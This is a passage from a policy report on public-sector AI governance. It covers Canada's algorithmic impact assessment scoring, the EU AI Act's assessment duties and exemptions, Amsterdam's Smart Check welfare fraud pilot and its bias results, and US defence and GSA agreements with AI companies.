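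Critics of the old office thought its studies took too long and overlapped with other agencies' work. That overlap has grown because GAO set up its own science and technology team in 2019. Congress asked the National Academy of Public Administration to study the question, and the academy found gaps in the advice members were getting. It recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service and adding a small office for a science adviser, rather than reviving the old office.

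A revived office could help Congress write better rules, but it would probably not have found an error like the one in OxRec, because the original office mostly studied whole technologies, not the code of particular systems. The Dutch House set up a permanent committee on digital affairs in 2021, but OxRec's formulas stayed swapped for another four years. Committees could benefit more from a few specialists who know which test results to request before an agency signs a contract. More expertise would have made less difference to WISeR, since members understood the payment formula well enough to vote against it in 2025.

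## Impact assessments required before use

Members of Congress could object to WISeR six months before it started because CMS had published how it would pay the companies. Most government AI systems start without such notice. Some governments therefore require an agency to complete an impact assessment before it puts a system into use. The assessment can keep a system out of use, but only if somebody checks the answers and a bad answer has consequences.

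OMB's 2025 memorandum requires US agencies to assess high-impact uses of AI, but ICE began scoring résumés with AI before it had finished its assessment. Canadian federal departments have had to assess new systems since April 2020, using a questionnaire with a public scoring formula. The EU's AI Act will impose a similar duty on public bodies from December 2027.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making comes from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers that oversees government spending and administration. The directive binds about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It applies when an automated system makes or supports a decision that affects a person's legal rights, privileges or interests.

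The directive covers a system if it shows an official a score or a summary, even if the official makes the final decision. This avoids the American argument over whether AI is the "principal basis" for a decision. The directive would clearly cover the hypothetical tool that ranks benefit claims by fraud risk.

The senior official in charge of the programme is responsible for the assessment. It has 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The department answers them at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to confirm that the answers match the system it built. It must consult its lawyers at the concept stage, and its privacy officials should read the assessment before the final version is published on a government website.

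The risk answers can add up to 169 points, and the safeguards to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the safeguard points, which means 62 or more, takes 15% off its risk score:

impact score = risk points / 169, or 0.85 × risk points / 169 with strong safeguards

A score of up to 25% puts the system at Level I (little or no impact), up to 50% at Level II (moderate), up to 75% at Level III (high) and anything above that at Level IV (very high).

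### Duties at the four levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* does not prohibit a system at any score, but a higher level adds duties. The table lists the main ones from the April 2023 text.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
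| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus documents on how the system works | Same as Level III |
| Final decision | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A person must decide | A person must decide |
| Staff training | None | Written documentation | Documentation and a course | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Special approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board |

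At every level, departments must test for bias before launch, monitor the results and tell people how to challenge a decision. From Level II upwards, they must also publish the peer review, or a plain summary of it, before the system goes into use.

The government amended the directive again in June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the changes strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials. The directive still has four levels, with more peer review and human involvement at higher levels.

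The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft from November 2024, suggests what officials thought was missing. It added accuracy to what departments must test before launch, whereas the 2023 text mentioned only bias and other factors that could make results unfair. It also required departments to record complaints and when staff overrule the system. It would have required them to send the Secretariat a summary before launch of how the system was fair and effective, but it did not give the Secretariat a veto.

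### Scoring the claims tool

Suppose a Canadian department bought the claims tool. The table uses the topics and maximum scores from the current questionnaire. The tool's points are illustrative, since a department would calculate them from its answers to each question.

| Area | Topics that matter for this tool | Maximum | Claims tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Disadvantaged clients; people may try to exploit the system | 22 | 12 |
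| System | What it can do; a vendor developed it | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | How well it can explain a ranking; whether it keeps learning | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | Which kind of decision it supports | 8 | 2 |
| Impact | Loss of income, how long it lasts, whether the department can undo it | 52 | 27 |
| Data | Personal information, its sensitivity and its sources | 55 | 34 |
| Total | | 169 | 92 |

The score is 92 out of 169, or about 54%, so the tool is at Level III. The deputy head would have to approve it, and a person would have to make every final decision.

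If the department also claims 62 safeguard points, the tool's score falls to about 46% and it drops to Level II. The tool then needs no approval from the deputy head, and the directive would let it stop payments without a human decision. Rewarding departments for good safeguards is reasonable, but this reward lets them drop two of the most important ones. The all-or-nothing threshold is also odd, because a department with 61 points gets no reduction and so has a strong reason to find one more point to claim.

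Missing information can also lower the score, because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for the safeguard questions, where a low score means no credit, but it counts unknown risks as harmless. Suppose the vendor won't say where its training data came from, and three unknown answers lower the score by nine points, to 83, or 49%. The tool is then at Level II again. If unknown risks got the highest score instead, vendors would have a reason to answer.

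Very few systems are likely to need the Treasury Board's approval. A system that scored all 60 possible points for its decision and its impact, and 60% of the points in the other four areas, would have a total of about 125, or 74%, which is still Level III. The directive says Level IV decisions often have irreversible and perpetual effects, but moderate scores for data and project management can keep a system with such effects at Level III.

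Real assessments can score much lower than the invented one. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning tool that helps manage the workload in Employment Insurance, the country's unemployment benefit, gives the tool 30 risk points and places it at Level I. It therefore needed no peer review and no notice to claimants. That may be right, because the tool helped decide which files officers should deal with first. The department used an older questionnaire, and the scoring has changed several times since the directive began. The Secretariat's own team calls the assessment a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*.

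### What Canada's assessments leave out

Departments do not have to assess systems they developed or bought before April 2020 until they significantly modify them. Applying a system to a new group of clients or upgrading its analysis counts as a significant modification, but routine retraining usually doesn't. If a Canadian department had launched OxRec in April 2018, as the Dutch probation service did, it could have run the tool with the swapped formulas for eight years without having to assess it.

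When the directive changes, departments get extra time to bring the systems it already covers into line. They had until April 2024 to do so after the 2023 amendments. After the 2025 amendments, they had until 24 June 2026, according to *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector* in The Button Newsletter, which comes from a consultancy.

The directive exempts some institutions entirely. The most important is probably the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and pays the national child benefit. The directive also does not apply to national security systems, though the government encourages departments to follow as much of it as they can. Pilots get less leeway than in the United States, because the directive applies in full if a pilot's output contributes to decisions about real clients.

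Evidence on compliance is patchy. In April 2024 Joanna Redden of Western University in Ontario published a register of about 300 automated tools, nearly all of them federal. Departments had published fewer than 20 assessments by then. Many of the other tools didn't need one, because the register also included experiments, older tools and systems that make no decisions about people. But when an assessment is missing, outsiders can't tell whether the department was exempt or never did one.

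The government seems to have had a similar problem. To compile its first AI register in 2025, it used access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions as well as the published assessments. The register covers more than automated decisions, so it needed other sources anyway, but these are an indirect way for a government to find out which AI systems its own departments use.

### The EU's assessment before first use

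Most of the duties in the EU's 2024 AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. An annex lists the main kinds, including AI that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them. The list would probably cover the claims tool.

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the law with this year's changes marked. Under Article 27, a public body must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses most of the listed systems. The same goes for private companies that provide public services. The assessment has to describe:

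- how the body will use the system in its work;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect;
- what specific harm those people could suffer;
- how staff will oversee the system;
- what the body will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The body then sends the results to its national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the act, but doesn't have to wait for a reply. The act sets no level of risk at which the body must give up its plan, and it leaves each country to decide how far regulators may fine public authorities.

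The Canadian questionnaire produces a score from fixed questions, while the European assessment is mostly description. This makes the European assessment harder to manipulate by adjusting answers to stay under a threshold, but also harder to compare with other assessments. In similar cases, a public body may rely on an earlier assessment or one the vendor wrote. This saves work when twenty towns buy the same product, but a town could copy a description of another town's staff and residents.

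Public bodies may not use a listed system that its vendor has failed to register in an EU database. They must also record their own use of the system there, with a summary of the assessment. Systems for policing, migration and border control include some of those that can do people the most harm, but their entries go into a part of the database that the public can't see and don't need the summary.

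The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, reduced the paperwork. Public bodies may now refer to their data protection assessment in their fundamental rights assessment instead of repeating it, which seems sensible. The EU's AI Office already had to produce a questionnaire to help them with the fundamental rights assessment, and it must now leave room for these references. Another change is harder to defend. A vendor can decide that its system is not high-risk even though it falls into a listed category, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The vendor must still register the system, but no longer has to include a summary of its reasons. Regulators can ask for the full reasoning, but journalists and the people affected can't.

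### Systems already in public service

The same regulation postponed the duties for the listed systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Union says it did so because the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their regulators in time.

Older systems have longer to comply. Under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market or in use on the starting date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must also comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. The 2026 regulation didn't change that deadline, but the starting date is now 16 months later, so systems launched in those months also count as older systems. A city that launches a welfare tool in November 2027 can wait two years and eight months before it has to comply, while a city that launches the same tool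 a month later may have to finish its assessment before launch.

The exemption applies to a "type and model" of system, so if one customer was using a product before December 2027, others may be able to start using it later on the same terms, as long as the vendor doesn't change the design. A public body could therefore buy a fraud tool in 2029 and argue that it needs no assessment until August 2030. The rule spares vendors from certifying the same product twice, but an impact assessment is supposed to examine a particular agency and the people it deals with, and those differ from one buyer to the next.

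For OxRec, the deadline would come 12 years and four months after the Dutch probation service began using it. If the service brings the tool back before December 2027, it may be able to wait until 2030, but probably not if it later changes the weights significantly. The law therefore gives the service a small incentive to hurry the redesign or put off later corrections.

### Whether OxRec counts as AI

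These duties apply only to systems that meet the act's definition of AI. Such a system is machine-based, works with some degree of autonomy, and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The definition excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people.

The Dutch inspectors decided that OxRec met it. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening* ("What falls under the AI Act"), in the Dutch law journal NJB, reports that they decided three other tools used by the probation service, STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, did not. Those three help officers estimate the risk that someone will commit another sexual offence. Like OxRec, they turn facts about a person into an estimate that a judge may see.

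There are reasonable arguments for and against counting OxRec as AI. Its developers used a statistical method to learn the weights from Swedish records instead of writing them as rules. But the weights have not changed since, and the software only does arithmetic that an officer could do by hand. Guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025 add to the doubt, because they exclude some uses of linear and logistic regression from the definition. OxRec was built with Cox regression, which is closely related to both.

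If OxRec is AI, it is almost certainly high-risk. *Probation services in light of the European Artificial Intelligence AI Act* (2024) classes individual assessments of the risk of offending as high-risk. The act bans such assessments when they rest solely on profiling or personality traits, but the paper found no evident Dutch example of that. If OxRec is not AI, the probation service does not have to carry out a fundamental rights assessment or registration, now or in 2030. The swapped formulas were an ordinary programming mistake and would have done the same damage whether or not OxRec counts as AI.

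An agency could even change the answer while barely changing the tool. It could multiply OxRec's weights by ten, round them, and print them as a points table, with 4 points for drug misuse and minus 14 for being a woman. Officers would get nearly the same estimates, but the agency could then argue that its software merely adds up points by written rules.

Lawmakers had a reason to limit the AI Act's scope, since an act that covered every spreadsheet would create too much paperwork for regulators. A tool outside the act can still need an assessment under European data protection law, which requires one when the processing of personal data is likely to put people at high risk, whether or not the software is AI. But the Dutch police never carried out that assessment for iTrechter. In December 2025 the Algorithm Register classed OxRec as "impactful" and had nothing in the field for an impact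 assessment. The probation service may have done one without listing it, but the empty field did not prevent the entry's publication.

The Dutch interior ministry (BZK) suggests a partial remedy in *AI-verordening Handreiking AI-systemen*, its guide for government organisations. The guide advises them to list all their algorithms before working out which ones are AI, because the legal definition may not match the way staff use the word. That step is optional, though, and in a Tweede Kamer debate in the 2024–2025 session, a member noted that the government did not intend to make a separate inventory of algorithms that profile people by risk.

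Canada's directive suits tools like these better because it covers regression and hand-written rules as well as machine learning, provided the system replaces or assists somebody's judgement. All four Dutch tools would be covered if they were new. But the directive leaves out software that only automates a calculation or applies criteria fixed by law. A program that calculates pensions using a statutory formula would be exempt, even though a programmer could swap two formulas there just as easily.

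### Whether assessments become paperwork

Critics of impact assessments say that officials learn to fill them in without changing anything. Canada's experience gives the critics some support. Before the 2023 amendments, Secretariat staff reviewed how the directive was working. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, lists peer review, periodic review and the timing of publication among the challenges. The amended directive then required departments to publish both the assessment and the peer review before launch. An assessment that appears after a system has started may still be a useful record, but it comes too late to stop the launch.

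Publishing an impact assessment on time doesn't guarantee that a system works. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* lists an assessment of how ArriveCAN, the app that travellers to Canada had to use during the pandemic, recognised proof of vaccination. Canada's Auditor General reported that a faulty update in June 2022 caused the app to wrongly tell about 10,000 travellers to quarantine. The assessment covered one function of the app, so it would be unfair to say that it should have caught the fault, but answering questions about a project doesn't uncover software bugs.

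Studies of buyers' checklists partly support the critics. More than half of the AI FactSheets that Kuehnert and colleagues examined contained no performance results. But Johnson and colleagues describe a city director who had the power to reject a secretive vendor and used it. One city is weak evidence, though it is consistent with what happened in the federal government, where several agencies missed an OMB deadline that carried no penalty.

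It is harder to show that an assessment has ever changed a decision, partly because Canadian departments publish only the final version, for systems that are about to start. If a team drops an idea after a bad score in the design phase, the public record doesn't show it. The assessments that had the greatest effect may therefore be unpublished, and critics can't prove their case from the published ones either.

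Departments could settle much of this dispute with little effort by publishing the first assessment alongside the final one. Readers could then see whether a team had removed a data source, added a human decision or only reworded its answers. If the two versions were nearly always identical, the critics would have a strong case.

### Who can stop a system

Self-assessment is the cheapest design, and the people who run a programme know most about it, but they also want it to start on time. In Canada, the department's own answers determine whether an outside expert reviews the system, so a mistake in the score can remove the person most likely to notice it. The EU also relies on self-assessment for most private vendors. Of the systems on the act's list, only biometric ones may need outside certification.

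An outside reviewer can catch more, depending on what they are shown. Canadian departments may choose an expert from another government body, a university, an advocacy group, a trade union or a private firm, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The department picks the reviewer and may pay for the work, which is a mild conflict of interest. The reviewer also can't block the launch. Publication partly makes up for these weaknesses, because the public can see when a department ignores a critical review.

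The 2023 text also allows a department to publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead. This is a poor substitute, because a reviewer has to test the agency's own software. OxRec's developers, for example, had published the model in a medical journal, but the Dutch mistakes were not in the model.

Approval by a separate body is the strongest design. Canada requires it only at Level IV, where the decision belongs to ministers, who answer to parliament but are unlikely to examine the code. European data protection law relies on a more technical body, the data protection authority. An organisation must consult the authority before it starts processing data if an assessment finds a high risk that the organisation can't reduce. The authority normally has eight weeks to respond, can take six more in complex cases, and can forbid the processing. But the organisation decides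 whether the remaining risk is high, so it can avoid the consultation by judging its own safeguards generously.

The drawback of separate approval is mostly delay. US agencies reported 445 high-impact uses in 2025. If each took one reviewer three weeks, reviewing them all would take 1,335 weeks, or about 29 years of work. A team of ten would need almost three years, and agencies would keep adding new systems during that time. Some useful tools would have to wait for approval, and officials would have another reason to describe a system as low-risk.

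A government could keep that queue short by letting agencies assess most systems themselves and requiring separate approval only when a system can affect someone's liberty, income or medical care. The approving body should also rescore a random sample of the systems that agencies rated low-risk, since otherwise nobody would test those ratings. Where possible, it should complete both reviews before the agency signs a contract, because refusing a system after the purchase means writing off money already spent. The final Canadian assessment and the European one may both come after the purchase.

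Even a strict approving body can judge only the evidence it has, and before launch much of that evidence is prediction. For a tool like the claims ranking, the body could make approval depend on the results of a limited trial. Amsterdam gave up its welfare model at that stage.

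## Trial runs that can stop a system

A trial can check an impact assessment's predictions against real cases. An agency can test the system on past cases, run it silently while staff work as usual, or let staff use it on a limited number of real cases. These methods find different errors, so a system can pass one and fail another. Amsterdam's welfare model did well on old applications after some corrections, but the city dropped it after trying it on new ones.

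### Past cases, silent runs and live pilots

Testing on past cases is the cheapest method. The hypothetical benefits agency could run its fraud tool on 10,000 old claims and compare the flags with what its investigators found at the time. This can reveal programming errors, low accuracy and differences between groups without affecting any claimant.

However, the agency knows the truth only about claims that somebody investigated. If its investigators mostly checked self-employed people, its records will show many frauds by the self-employed and few by anyone else, partly because other people were rarely checked. A tool that reproduces the investigators' habits will do well on this test.

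In a silent run, the tool scores new claims as they arrive, but investigators don't see the scores. The agency learns whether the link to its records works, whether today's claims resemble the old ones, and how many claims the tool would flag each week. It can also compare the tool with its staff on the same claims. For a fair comparison, it has to investigate the claims that only the tool flagged, plus a random sample of those that neither the tool nor the staff flagged.

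A silent run can't show how investigators will behave once they see the scores. They may trust the scores too much, ignore them, or spend so long on flagged claims that other claimants have to wait. To find out, the agency needs a live pilot, in which staff use the scores and mistakes can hurt people. It should therefore limit the number of cases and be able to reverse decisions quickly. Ideally, it would also randomly assign claims to the tool or the old process. If every claim goes through the tool, the agency can't easily tell whether the tool or something else caused a change in outcomes.

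There is little published evidence from live use. For example, Galdón-Clavell points out that researchers have tested models on data from Germany's public employment service, but the service never deployed them.

### How many cases a trial needs

A small trial can easily miss a large difference between two groups. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number of cases needed is:

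cases per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices, a 5% chance of a false alarm if the groups are really the same and an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the stated size.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives realistic rates for an example. The first version of Amsterdam's model wrongly flagged 13.70% of Dutch applicants and 17.68% of non-Dutch applicants:

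cases per group = 7.85 × (0.118 + 0.146) / 0.0398² ≈ 1,300

The trial would need about 2,600 applications if the groups were equally large. If only one applicant in five were non-Dutch, it would need about 4,300. It would also need more cases if errors were rarer. With error rates of 5% and 6.5%, which have about the same relative difference, it would need about 3,800 people in each group.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

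When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can ask for bank records, summon the applicant and, in some cases, visit the person's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch) to take over the caseworker's decision about which applications to send. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find a real problem in a larger share of cases.

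Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives the most detailed account. The city shared the model and its documentation, but privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so city officials ran the journalists' tests on the real data and sent back the totals. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports says it believes this arrangement was the first of its kind. When the city reran parts of its own analysis, the results were similar to the earlier numbers, but it could not reproduce them exactly.

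The aim was partly to protect applicants, since people who receive too much welfare have to pay it back. The city projected that Smart Check would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how each fact about an applicant affects the score. The model used 15 facts, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and left out gender, nationality and age. It flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

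The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of them carried the label "investigation-worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city admitted that staff could interpret the label differently.

### The bias test and the correction

The city chose to measure fairness by comparing the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. By this measure, the first model treated non-Dutch applicants worse. But 39.6% of the Dutch applicants it flagged were flagged wrongly, compared with 33.3% of the non-Dutch applicants it flagged. If the city had cared most about how reliable a flag was, it would have worried about Dutch applicants instead.

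In May 2022 analysts ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This came close to a silent run, although the applications were months old. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which agencies rarely do before launching a model.

The analysts tried to correct the bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that merited investigation, they gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. They did the reverse for cases where nothing was wrong. This weakened the link in the training data between facts common among non-Western applicants and cases that merited investigation. The table shows who was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

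| Stage | By nationality | By gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch applicants | Women |
| First model, on 2021–22 applications | Non-Dutch applicants, by about 30%; non-Western nationals, almost twice as likely as Western ones | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, before the pilot | Almost no difference | Men, as before |
| Corrected model, in the live pilot | Dutch applicants | Women, by 22% |

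The correction widened the gap between parents and other applicants. The city missed this because its bias analysis did not look at whether applicants had children. The nationality gap had nearly disappeared, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, so the city decided to go ahead with a live pilot.

### Objections before the pilot

The city had first presented its plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 people, including welfare recipients and advocates, that advised the city on welfare. According to Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), the council gave valuable input on the design. The team removed age and some other variables in response.

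The council still wanted the project stopped. In March 2022, two months before the first bias test, it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights. It considered it disproportionate to analyse everyone's personal data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The council also objected to the city using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control, according to Openresearch.amsterdam. Paul de Koning, who later managed the pilot, doubted that any version would have persuaded the whole council.

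Hans de Zwart, a former head of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom who advised the city, objected that correcting the model for nationality could leave it unfair to a smaller group, such as women with a migration background, and that the city would have trouble noticing. The sample-size formula supports him. If such a group made up a tenth of applicants, the city would need nearly 8,000 applications to detect a gap as large as the one in the example.

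Other reviewers approved the project, including the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public Algorithm Register entry on Smart Check, lists a data protection assessment and a human rights assessment, and states that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. Members of the elected city council heard about the project only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot.

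### The live pilot

The pilot ran between April and August 2023, though accounts differ on the exact months, and covered nearly 1,600 applications. When an application was flagged, one employee checked whether it needed investigating, another investigated it, and a third made the final decision.

Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reported that the corrected model had passed the test phase but failed in real use. The journalists found that it led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off of 0.56 was too low, which would be consistent with a model trained on data where half the cases had a problem. The city could have fixed that by raising the cut-off, but the reversed bias was harder to explain.

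The city's own evaluation was more favourable. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city concluded that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive.

Both accounts could be right about bias. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 15% of men and 18.3% of women, a rate 22% higher than men's. A trial would need about 2,000 people of each sex to detect that difference reliably, but the pilot had fewer than 1,600 people in total. The journalists could have measured a real gap in the pilot data that the city could not distinguish from chance.

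The disagreement about performance is harder to settle because the accounts also differ on what caseworkers did during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old selection method, so the city could no longer compare the two. The Algorithm Register's description may explain the confusion, since an employee checked applications only after the model had flagged them. That check protected applicants, but it was not an independent selection by caseworkers. The journalists' conclusion probably deserves more weight, because Lighthouse Reports published its data and code, while the city's summary gives no figures.

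De Koning and others on the team wanted to continue testing for about 12 months. That would probably have provided enough cases to measure the larger gaps, but it would also have exposed more applicants to a model that might discriminate. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he had stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The council agreed with his decision the following April.

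### Whether the trial was a success

The trial was arguably a success because the city stopped a faulty system after a few months and 1,600 applications. By contrast, the Dutch probation service, at its usual rate, had made more than 300,000 estimates with OxRec by the time inspectors reported their first findings. Amsterdam had also tested the model for bias, consulted critics and opened its work to journalists. None of the assessments on paper had predicted that the bias would reverse, so the city could find this out only by trying the model on new applications.

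Critics think the city should have refused the project at the start. The city worked on it for four years and spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, recalled a colleague suggesting that the money could have paid for more staff to contact residents in person. De Zwart wanted to know why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

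The cost alone is weak evidence against the trial. If the projected savings were right, a one-in-four chance of success would have been enough for the expected savings to cover the cost within a year of launch. But the projection came from the city itself and leaves out the distress of people who were investigated but had done nothing wrong.

The critics have a stronger argument about the order of events. A trial could show whether Smart Check selected applications well, but it could not settle whether the city should score every applicant to find a small number of frauds. The elected council could have debated that in 2021, before the city had spent most of the money. If the council had said yes, the city could have run the corrected model on new applications for a year without using its scores to send anyone to an investigator. This might have revealed the reversed bias.

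After stopping the model, Amsterdam went back to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, saw returning to the existing process as a decision too. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate welfare applications again.

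### Trials in US agencies

The US Department of Veterans Affairs hired a single vendor to develop SoKat, a suicide-risk tool meant to alert crisis responders, but dropped it before production because its improvement over existing tools did not justify the extra cost. Making that comparison before full use was sensible, but nobody recorded the lessons, so staff working on other suicide-prevention tools might pay to discover the same problems again.

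Officials from the Maven programme told GAO that they gave several AI vendors relatively small contracts to test their products before committing to larger purchases. This made it cheaper to reject a product, because the programme had spent only a small amount on it and still had other vendors to choose from. Paying several vendors costs more at first, so this approach suits large purchases better than cheap office software.

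According to its officials, GSA also ran a suite of reliability tests on several AI products before awarding multi-year contracts for USAi, its chatbot platform.

GAO does not report how many products failed tests at Maven or GSA, or whether the tests changed a decision. SoKat is therefore the only one of these cases that clearly shows a federal agency stopping a system before full use.

### What makes a trial a real gate

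A trial can stop a system only if someone has decided beforehand what would count as failure. Amsterdam planned to judge Smart Check on bias and effectiveness, but its condition on discrimination required certainty, which no trial can provide. The city could have set a limit instead, such as launching only if the results ruled out a gap between groups of more than two percentage points in wrongful flags. If the model wrongly flagged about 15% of each group, ruling out such a gap would take roughly 2,450 people per group, even if the trial found no difference.

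A weaker rule would let the agency launch unless the trial found a statistically significant difference. That would give agencies a reason to run small trials, which rarely find one. With 800 people in each group and the same error rate, a trial could measure no gap when the true gap was as large as 3.5 points. The agency should also set a limit for overall performance relative to what its staff already achieve, and a date on which the trial ends unless somebody approves an extension. Without an end date, a "pilot" can go on for years without the safeguards that a full launch requires.

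Someone outside the project should judge the results. Smart Check's developers had worked on it for years, and some of them wanted to continue after disappointing results. They may have been right that more data would help, but they were poorly placed to decide whether applicants should bear the risk. Groot Wassink could overrule them, but he was also responsible for the welfare department and worried about political criticism. An auditor or a separate approval body would be more independent, but it would need to see the individual results as well as the team's summary.

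The budget also has to allow for failure. Suppose the claims agency expects its fraud tool to save ten salaries and cuts those jobs on the first day of the pilot. If the tool fails, nobody is left to do the work the old way, and managers will be tempted to explain away the results. Until the trial is over, the agency should keep those staff and leave the savings out of its budget. It can also sign a small contract for the trial with an option to buy the full system, so that it owes the vendor nothing more if the tool fails.

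## Reviewing partnerships between governments and AI companies before they begin

An agency that tries out a system under a small contract has terms it can enforce. Some of the largest arrangements between governments and AI companies begin in other ways. A defence department may pay for prototypes under an agreement mostly exempt from procurement law, a ministry may sign a non-binding memorandum, or a company may offer its chatbot to a whole government for a dollar. The law requires some review of each, but little of that review concerns how officials will use the AI.

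### Agreements outside ordinary procurement

The Department of Defense's four agreements with AI companies in July 2025 were other transaction agreements for prototypes. Such agreements can ease the worries of companies that rarely work for the government. According to GAO, those worries include losing their intellectual property, waiting too long for an award, and setting up the special accounting systems that government contracts can require.

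In 2025, section 4022 of title 10 of the US Code set checks for prototype agreements according to their value. For an agreement worth between $100 million and $500 million, a senior procurement official had to confirm in writing that it met the legal conditions and that this type of agreement was essential to the project's success. For one worth more than $500 million, the department also had to notify Congress's defence committees 30 days in advance. Each of the four agreements had a ceiling of $200 million, so none reached the threshold for notifying Congress, though together they could cost $800 million.

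The legal conditions mostly concern who takes part and who pays. One way to meet them is to give a significant role to a company that is new to defence work. The conditions don't require anyone to assess how the military will use the AI. If the department chose the company competitively and the prototype succeeds, the project can move to full production without another competition.

The public learned little about these deals. The Pentagon's notice of OpenAI's agreement was a single paragraph. It gave the agreement's maximum value and the department's initial commitment of about $2 million, and mentioned prototypes for both "warfighting and enterprise" purposes. The law also lets the department withhold companies' proposals and confidential technical information from freedom-of-information requests for five years.

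The Air Force used an even less familiar route, the "partnership intermediary agreement", which lets an outside organisation connect the military with companies and researchers. GAO found that the Air Force had worked with the Wright Brothers Institute under such an agreement to support the development of a chatbot similar to ChatGPT.

Britain has signed memoranda of understanding with AI companies, including Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* reports that officials at the technology ministry call these partnerships "collaborations" rather than procurement, because they want to develop and expand the tools instead of using them off the shelf. The government published both memoranda, which bind neither side and commit no money, so procurement law did not require a competition, and no outside body had to review them.

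A memorandum can still affect a later purchase, because the company gets to know the officials and their problems before its competitors do. In January 2026, Anthropic announced that the ministry had selected it to help build and test an assistant for job seekers on the government's website. The selection doesn't prove favouritism, but a government should compare suppliers before it has spent a year working with one of them.

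The third type of deal falls partly within the procurement system. GSA launched its OneGov strategy in April 2025 to negotiate for the whole US government, and in August it announced agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI and Anthropic offered their products for as little as $1. Privacy International argues that such prices entrench the big companies and shut out smaller ones that can't afford to match them.

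An agency that buys through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule still needs an authorization to operate and has to follow OMB's rules if its use is high-impact. Privacy International therefore goes too far when it describes a place on the schedule as a seal of approval that frees buyers from doing federal compliance checks themselves. But a busy office could easily treat GSA's negotiation as a review of the product. GSA's announcements covered the products and prices, not how agencies would use them.

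### Testing a model and reviewing its use

Governments can also examine an AI model before its maker releases it. On 5 May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

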